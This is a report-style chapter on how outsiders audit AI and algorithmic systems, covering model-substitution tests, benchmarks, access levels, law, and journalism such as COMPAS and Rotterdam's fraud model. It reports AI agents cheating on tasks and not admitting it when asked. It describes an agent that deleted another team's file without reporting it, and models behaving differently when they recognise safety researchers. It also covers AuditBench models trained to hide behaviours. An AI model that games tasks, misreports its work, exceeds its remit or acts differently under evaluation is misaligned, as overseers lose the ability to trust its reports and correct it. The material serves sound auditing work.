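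The researchers tried this on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models, and the false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% for any of them. They then mixed in answers from other models at a rate of one in ten. With 200 requests, they detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. The method failed completely in one combination, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that case was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

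When few providers cheat, a positive result is weaker evidence of cheating than the test's error rates suggest. If one provider in twenty cheats, and the test catches 70% of cheats and wrongly flags 7% of honest providers, only about a third of the flagged providers are cheating. Testing a flagged provider again helps if the false alarm was due to chance, but not if the provider's unusual settings trigger it every time.

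Testers also have to decide what counts as a substitution, because some providers compress a model's weights to save money. The rank-based test treats any observable change, including one caused by compression, as a departure from the advertised model. The *API-TAIL* researchers counted services with 8-bit weights as honest and analysed those with 4-bit weights separately. Customers of a closed model such as GPT-6.2 can't use either method, because they have no genuine copy to run.

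### Models that recognise the tester

A company could give known testers a better version of its product, as Volkswagen did in emissions tests. AI models can also treat people differently even if no one at the company planned it. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, measured such differences in treatment with a design close to a paired test, keeping the tasks the same and changing only the user's identity.

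Researchers ran Anthropic's Claude models in Claude Code, a coding tool that includes the logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads. They created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, people with invented names at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests.

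Claude was less confident with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, on average by 1.4 percentage points that it would act as it had just said and by 1.5 points that it would solve a hard problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and stopped to reason more often, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 10 in the borderline requests. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in confidence and grades in the same direction, so the employer seems to explain part of the effect.

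Some individuals' names produced much larger shifts. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, lowered Claude's confidence in the dilemmas by 5 points, almost eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary names. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI.

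Askell was among the most extreme of 280 people, and picking someone for an extreme result tends to slightly exaggerate their effect. But the researchers tested her identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence with her identity than with those of ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant in 16. When the researchers repeated the full test on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the identity of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, produced the largest overall shift, and Askell's ranked 45th.

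An average shift of one or two points would not change the conclusions of most audits, and the study did not test whether models cheat less or hide dangerous abilities when they recognise a safety researcher. But an evaluator who logs in with her work address may see slightly different behaviour than the public does, and she might not learn this from the model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour also shifted.

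Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was not convinced by sampling random conversations, because this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Testers could partly address both concerns by running the same difficult scenarios from their own accounts and from ordinary ones, then comparing the results.

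### Comparing how often models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of models' behaviour in safety tests. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

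The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over the scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so a buyer shouldn't read much into the difference between 4.1% and 8.0%. But the gap between either figure and 50.9% is far too large to be chance. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the material they were reading.

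Other testers have reported very different rates of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes a study of 22 models on 23 such tasks, in which 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. An earlier American government audit had found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from the same benchmark. One percentage is a share of successful runs and the other a share of logs, and the testers may not have searched equally hard or defined cheating in the same way. The rate also depended on the prompt, falling from 33.0% to 8.5% as the researchers added increasingly strict instructions against cheating.

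The cheating rate of 0.8% applies to Gray Swan's scenarios and prompts, and a customer could see a very different rate in her own work. The ranking is more useful than the individual rates because every model faced the same scenarios.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, as they could with the Gender Shades photographs. But this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. A university group could repeat a random sample of the tests under a confidentiality agreement, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

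## What outsiders may see and what the law lets them do

Anyone with an account can run paired tests or ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times. An auditor needs the company's consent, or a law that compels access, to see a model's weights, its training data or the company's records. Even ordinary testing can break a company's terms of service, and American researchers have had to ask whether it could also be a crime.

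### The ladder of access

The table is ordered roughly from least access to most. Its example is the hypothetical bank whose loan model is supposed to ignore where applicants live.

| What the checker sees | What she could find out about the bank |
|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as offers that customers share | Whether offers differ between districts |
| Answers to queries at scale | Whether changing only the address changes the score, and by how much |
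| Logs, and the reasoning a language model writes before it answers | Which real customers the gap affected, and whether clerks overrode the model |
| Weights | Whether the model works out the neighbourhood from other data |
| Training data | Whether the model learned the gap from past lending decisions |
| Internal documents | Whether the bank tested for the gap before release, and what it found |
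| Staff | Who knew, and whether people follow the written procedures |

Checkers often have some levels of access but not others. A SOC 2 auditor reads documents and interviews staff but may never query the model. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but none of these documents.

Outside testers can need far fewer queries if the developer lets them read the probabilities from which a model picks each word. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with the dangerous answer, "yes", once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only the answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a "yes" even once. With the probabilities, she can see the 0.01% after a single query. This is less useful for long answers, because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways and she would have to add up the probabilities of them all.

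Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as part of access too. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got one week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release.

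According to Brundage and colleagues, how much an evaluator sees still depends mostly on the developer's goodwill, although a few evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, have had deeper access in trials.

### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only query a model will miss too much. Queries can reveal a fault, but no finite number of them can rule one out. The auditor also has to think of the right queries, and a developer who learns them can correct the model's answers without fixing the cause.

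Besides retraining the model to test its guardrails, an auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can also examine the numbers the model computes while it processes a question. To check whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, for example, she can try to tell from those numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal. If nobody can tell, that is better evidence against pandering than a long list of neutral answers. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

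Experiments since then only partly support the case for giving auditors a model's weights. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which made the model continue many different pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well, and one designed to push the model's internal state towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

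This result counts against Casper and colleagues less than it seems. The winning tool bypasses the chat format, and companies that sell closed models rarely let the public do that. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and sometimes failed to use good evidence its tools had produced. The researchers had also planted the behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that work on planted behaviours may not work on natural ones.

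White-box tools seem to help most when a model's explanations of its behaviour are missing or misleading. In the experiments in *Pando* (2026), some white-box methods worked better than questioning the model in those cases, but none did when the explanations were faithful. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning, the more often black-box auditors found it, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box audits may therefore work less well on newer models, which in Transluce's study rarely mentioned the user's identity even when it affected their behaviour.

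Queries may be enough to audit small models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that use 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict how the patient will fare. GPT-6 Astra, which could only ask for predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also described two neural networks without planted flaws about as well without their weights as with them. The bank's loan model is more like these than like a chatbot, so an auditor with unlimited queries could probably learn most of what it does. She would need to verify her findings, because 60% of the AI auditor's 1,089 checkable reports of problems failed the check. Most of those described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

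Access to documents and staff is probably the strongest part of the argument for deeper access, but none of these experiments tested its value. Querying a model, however many times, would not reveal that the company had found a fault and released the model anyway. But documents describe the system the company meant to build, which may differ from the one it built, so an auditor still has to query the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

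### Giving access without leaks

Developers restrict access mainly because they fear theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets that would help a rival build something similar, and logs contain customers' private conversations.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks of giving outsiders access, for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank. It draws on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. Its most relevant case is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and somebody published all of it, including the weights, on a file-sharing network. Most of the paper's other examples involve employees, hackers or ordinary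 customers. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but there is little evidence that auditors have been a major source of them.

The taskforce rated each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for each type of threat. It rated permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could use it to plant a backdoor. But it rated even plain queries as high risk for one threat, bypassing a model's safeguards. These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They recommend matching precautions to the type of access, with accounts that expire automatically, records of each session, and no more access than the test requires.

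The most flexible arrangement is for the auditor to work in a secure room on the developer's premises and leave without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. But on-site work is expensive and creates the familiarity that worries Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician.

The auditor can also work remotely by sending a program to the developer, whose servers run it on the model's weights and return only the results. Even the results can reveal secrets, since researchers have reconstructed part of a commercial model from the probabilities it returned. Someone has to decide which requests would reveal too much, and if the developer decides alone, it can block a test to avoid embarrassment.

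*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the video site Dailymotion tried this approach in 2023. Researchers wrote their code using mock data. Dailymotion, which could have refused their question, approved the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. They found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

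Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, so that the questions stay out of the model's training data. A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. Each side uses the hash to check that this is the software it agreed to before the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

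Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2, an old public model. The new trial was more realistic, but the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the chip's signature, so the enclave protected the questions better against accidental leaks than against dishonesty by Google. The evaluators also received only the model's outputs.

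### Testing without an invitation

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. It also lets companies sue. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service violated the Act. This mattered to researchers because paired tests often need fake accounts, which most sites forbid.

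In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by inventing job seekers and employers. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking the sites' terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling did not bind other courts, but the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, and he was allowed into the database.

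The court did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can. A tester who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from her own account is probably safe from prosecution. Her legal position is weaker if the company bans her and she opens another account under a false name.

Companies can also sue for breach of contract. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that hiQ Labs, a data company, had probably not violated the Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year another court found that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

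Outside researchers also risk violating Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and good-faith security research has one. In October 2024 the Librarian refused to add one for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' problems came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

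In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to remove those obstacles themselves. Midjourney had banned one of the group, the film illustrator Reid Southen, while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce frames from films. Under the legal safe harbour they proposed, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. A university or non-profit could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Without such promises, they wrote, some researchers choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts.

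Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover tests for racial bias, because racial bias isn't a security flaw.

Companies have moved slowly. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it. That March, OpenAI (2026) began rewarding reports of safety problems that are not security flaws. This is welcome but narrower than a safe harbour, which would also protect researchers who don't want to work through a company's programme.

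### A legal right to platform data

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can't simply refuse researchers access to data. The Act also requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. Researchers needed the help because X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

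For data that are already public, researchers apply directly to the platform. To get non-public data, they must become "vetted researchers", which means meeting seven conditions. They must:

- belong to a research organisation;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose their funding;
- be able to keep the data secure;
- ask only for data they need;
- study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children, or what platforms do about them;
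- publish their results free of charge.

Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator, either in their own country or in the one where the platform is based, usually Ireland. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether to grant access and sets the terms. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.

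One team requested TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026 because the application fell short on most of the criteria, the team reports in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not shown enough about its independence, its data security or why it needed those data. By 20 May researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Some of the delay may be because the system is new, but seven months is too long for a researcher studying an election to wait.

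Researchers have also had trouble getting public data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that platforms stalled requests and supplied poor data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Researchers and platforms also disagree about what "data" means, because the Act never defines the term. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms read it as anonymised totals in datasets they predefine. On that reading, a researcher could learn how many teenagers saw posts about dieting but could not see what one teenager's feed showed her over a month. The Weizenbaum Institute reads Article 40 as covering individual recommendation histories and even internal documents.

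This dispute may soon reach AI developers. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026. The duties begin four months after designation, so vetted researchers should be able to request non-public data about ChatGPT from December 2026. A request for logs of its answers about an election would fit the purpose of Article 40 well. A request for its weights would be much harder to win, since OpenAI could object that they are trade secrets.

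## How journalists investigate software and AI

A newspaper is not a research organisation, so its reporters can't normally get a platform's data under Article 40. They rely on public records, leaks, their own tests and people whom a system has hurt. Diakopoulos lists journalistic methods among those suited to auditing how an organisation governs its AI, where the auditor has to work out who knew what and when.

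### From a tip to a published story

The people a system treats badly are often the first to notice a fault, but each sees only one case. A homeowner who gets a low insurance offer can't tell whether it is a mistake or the insurer's policy, but a reporter who gathers many offers might be able to. According to Axios' *Who won the 2026 Pulitzer awards for journalism* (2026), one prize went to three San Francisco Chronicle reporters who investigated insurers' use of algorithmic tools and showed that the insurers had systematically undervalued homes that Californians had lost to fire.

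The reporter then needs documents or data. If a public body uses the system, she can request its records under freedom of information law. Private companies rarely have to answer such requests, so she may need an insider to leak documents, and she must confirm they are genuine. She can then test the system by running it, rebuilding part of it or comparing its predictions with what happened.

Careful newsrooms ask outside statisticians to look for mistakes before publication. Diakopoulos points out that a company has less room to dispute what the findings mean if it can't fault the method. Reporters also send their findings to the company and print its reply. This is fair to the company and protects reporters from error, because the company may have an innocent explanation that no outsider would have guessed.

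### "Machine Bias"

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was large, used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and was in a state with strong open-records laws.

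The Broward County sheriff's office gave ProPublica's reporters the COMPAS risk scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. When they checked a random sample of 400, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The reporters counted 5 and above as "higher risk" and defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The false positive rate in the table is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it had rated low risk.

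| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were therefore almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The ratio rose to about three to one when the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, a stricter cutoff than the original, which some critics thought was too low.

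Northpointe disputed the results before publication. According to ProPublica, the company described the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary, so the reporters could not tell what was causing the disparity. *Response to ProPublica*, which the company published under its later name, equivant, rejected the finding of racial bias. It mainly argued that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups, since similar shares of those who received one later reoffended. ProPublica's own figures, 63% and 59%, support this.

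### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how a score can be equally predictive for two groups and still make unequal errors. Let p be the base rate, meaning the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

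FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. The tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, all of them for people who do not reoffend, who make up a share 1 − p of the group.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those flagged reoffend and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. The groups differ only in the share who reoffend, which is 50% in one and 40% in the other.

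| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Rightly flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Adjusting the tool cannot remove the gap if the 60% and the 35% stay fixed. When the groups have different base rates, one of the three measures must differ between them unless the tool's flags are always right. ProPublica itself reported this research in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*.

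However, the arithmetic explains only part of the gap in Broward County, because COMPAS also missed a far larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones. If it had missed 28% of reoffenders in both groups, and 59% of the white defendants it flagged had still reoffended, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 32% for white defendants, which would have made the gap 13 points instead of 21. Missing fewer white reoffenders would have meant flagging more white defendants, probably by giving them a lower cutoff, which many people would also call unfair.

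Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) saw the dispute as fundamentally an ethical question. The answer depends partly on what officials do with the score. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use a high score to decide who gets help, in which case a false positive may even benefit the person. In a decision about jail, a false positive can take away an innocent person's freedom, so ProPublica's measure matters at least as much as Northpointe's.

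Both measures also count arrests rather than crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest black people for the same conduct, some of the tool's "correct" flags reflect that difference in policing, so equal predictive value is weaker evidence of fairness.

ProPublica published its data, which let others find its mistakes. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, it admitted a minor error affecting four of 10,985 defendants in one analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a more important error. ProPublica had left out people who did not reoffend but whose records covered less than two years, while keeping reoffenders with equally short records. The base rates in the table are therefore too high, as are the shares of people rated higher-risk who reoffended. The false positive rates are unaffected because they depend only on people who did not reoffend.

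Courts kept using COMPAS after the investigation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the tool's use in sentencing, according to The Washington Post. The investigation had more influence on researchers, who have used its data ever since to test definitions of fairness.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

ProPublica had only COMPAS's scores, but Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, wanted the code, trained model and training data for a complete system. It filed more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries, with correspondence and appeals in almost all of them (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities that reporters contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its model.

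From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used the model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1 by combining 500 decision trees, each a short chain of questions about the person. It used 315 facts, including age, sex, language skills and case workers' comments on a recipient's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Investigators visited some of them at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

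Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how the city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. When the reporters opened the code behind the charts, they found the real records, without names or phone numbers. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, they decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication.

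The reporters had the model and about 12,700 records, so they could run a paired test on a scale outsiders rarely manage. They made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They did the same for the other variables and also built profiles that changed several facts at once. They counted a person as flagged if the score would have been in the top tenth of the training data.

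| Comparison | How much likelier the model was to flag the first |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 times |

These figures show that the model raised people's risk scores for some traits. That matters under Dutch law because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination. But the city withheld the records of who had committed fraud, so the reporters could not calculate error rates, as ProPublica had, or check whether higher scores matched higher rates of fraud. Some of the people they invented were also improbable, such as a parent over 60 with a young child.

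The reporters found a more basic fault in the training data. Age affected the score more than anything else, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. According to the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right.

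Ten outside experts, including Chouldechova and Diakopoulos, reviewed the method. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had already stopped using the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could lead to biased results. The reporters therefore didn't cause the city to stop using the model, but they showed which people it had treated as more suspicious, and by how much.

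### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for similar material in early 2023, the city complied at once. The city was developing a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation and had tried hard to make it fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the reporters found over eight months of testing.

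The model used 15 facts about each applicant. These did not include sex or ethnic background, though some could be proxies for them. The table shows results for the first version of the model. A flag is "wrong" if the application did not need investigation.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
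| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. As in Broward County, the base rates differed. The figures imply that case workers had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones as needing investigation. The city admitted that the case workers' judgements were subjective.

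Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. To reduce this gap, the city retrained the model, giving non-Western applicants less weight among past cases that had needed investigation and more weight among those that had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate, but the gap between parents and other applicants had grown.

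Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, though Chouldechova's result rules out closing them all while base rates differ and the model still makes mistakes.

From June to August 2023 the city tried the new model on all incoming applications. The bias had reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not noticeably better than case workers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city shelved it that November. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, but it shows that a fairness test on old applications can guarantee little about how a model will treat new ones.

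European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters designed tests and the city ran them and returned totals, which the reporters had to trust. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A court or regulator might want an independent observer present during the tests.

### Meta's chatbot rules

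In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman called the passages erroneous and contrary to company policy, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. The company would not release the revised rules, so no outsider could check the change.

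That April, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. A company can call such behaviour a malfunction, but Meta could do so less easily once Reuters had the written rules. The rules alone, however, would not have shown how the chatbots behaved in practice.

The day after the Reuters story, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded every draft of the rules and records of who had changed them and why (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Kids Deserve Protection*, 2025). In September the FTC (2025), America's consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children. The story was probably only one of the causes, since the FTC's announcement does not mention Reuters and five of the seven companies are not part of Meta.

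New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over harm to children, obtained internal messages that Reuters had not reported in August. In one exchange, employees wrote that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. Meta accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents, and the filing contained no messages from Zuckerberg, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

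Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters (AP, *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*, 2026). In October it added supervision tools to its Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

### Strengths and limits

A reporter has no client to lose by reporting a fault. She can also protect a source who would never speak to an auditor chosen by his employer. Publication puts pressure on people with more power than she has, as Hawley's letter shows.

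Newsrooms have an incentive to find faults, because a scandal attracts readers and months of testing that find nothing wrong may not produce a story. Published investigations therefore can't be used to estimate what share of systems are faulty. Access also affects which systems journalists investigate. Lighthouse Reports made Rotterdam the centrepiece of its series because the city had opened its model, not because its practices were especially unusual. Officials elsewhere could conclude that secrecy is safer. Todd Feathers writes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) that most local governments are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

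Reporters cannot compel anyone to answer questions, which is a serious handicap when a company disputes a leaked figure. In November 2025 Horwitz reported, from other internal documents, that Meta had projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but would not disclose it, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. A regulator with access to Meta's accounts could settle the dispute, but readers cannot.

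Reuters was able to check some of the material by looking up five advertisers from an internal Meta report on the accounts that drew the most complaints about scams. Two were still active more than six months after the report, and Meta removed them when Reuters asked about them. Five accounts are too few to estimate how often Meta fails to act, but the two active ones showed that an account could stay up long after staff had singled it out.

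Investigations are also slow, legally risky and hard to repeat. Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to get the Rotterdam material, and had to consider data protection law before using it. Other reporters risk libel suits, or breach a site's terms when they test it with fake accounts. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the reporters tested only the last version. Few newsrooms return to a system after the story runs, though the trade magazine Computer Weekly followed the British Post Office's accounting software for more than a decade.

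## Bug bounties, public contests and reports from users

Lighthouse Reports needed nearly two years to obtain one city's fraud model. A company can help outsiders find faults in its systems faster by inviting thousands of people to look at once. It can pay a bounty for each valid flaw, hold a contest with prizes for the best testers, or give its users a way to complain. Researchers can also ask users to donate records of what a system showed them, with or without the company's help.

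What people send depends largely on what they stand to gain.

| Method | What participants gain | What they tend to send |
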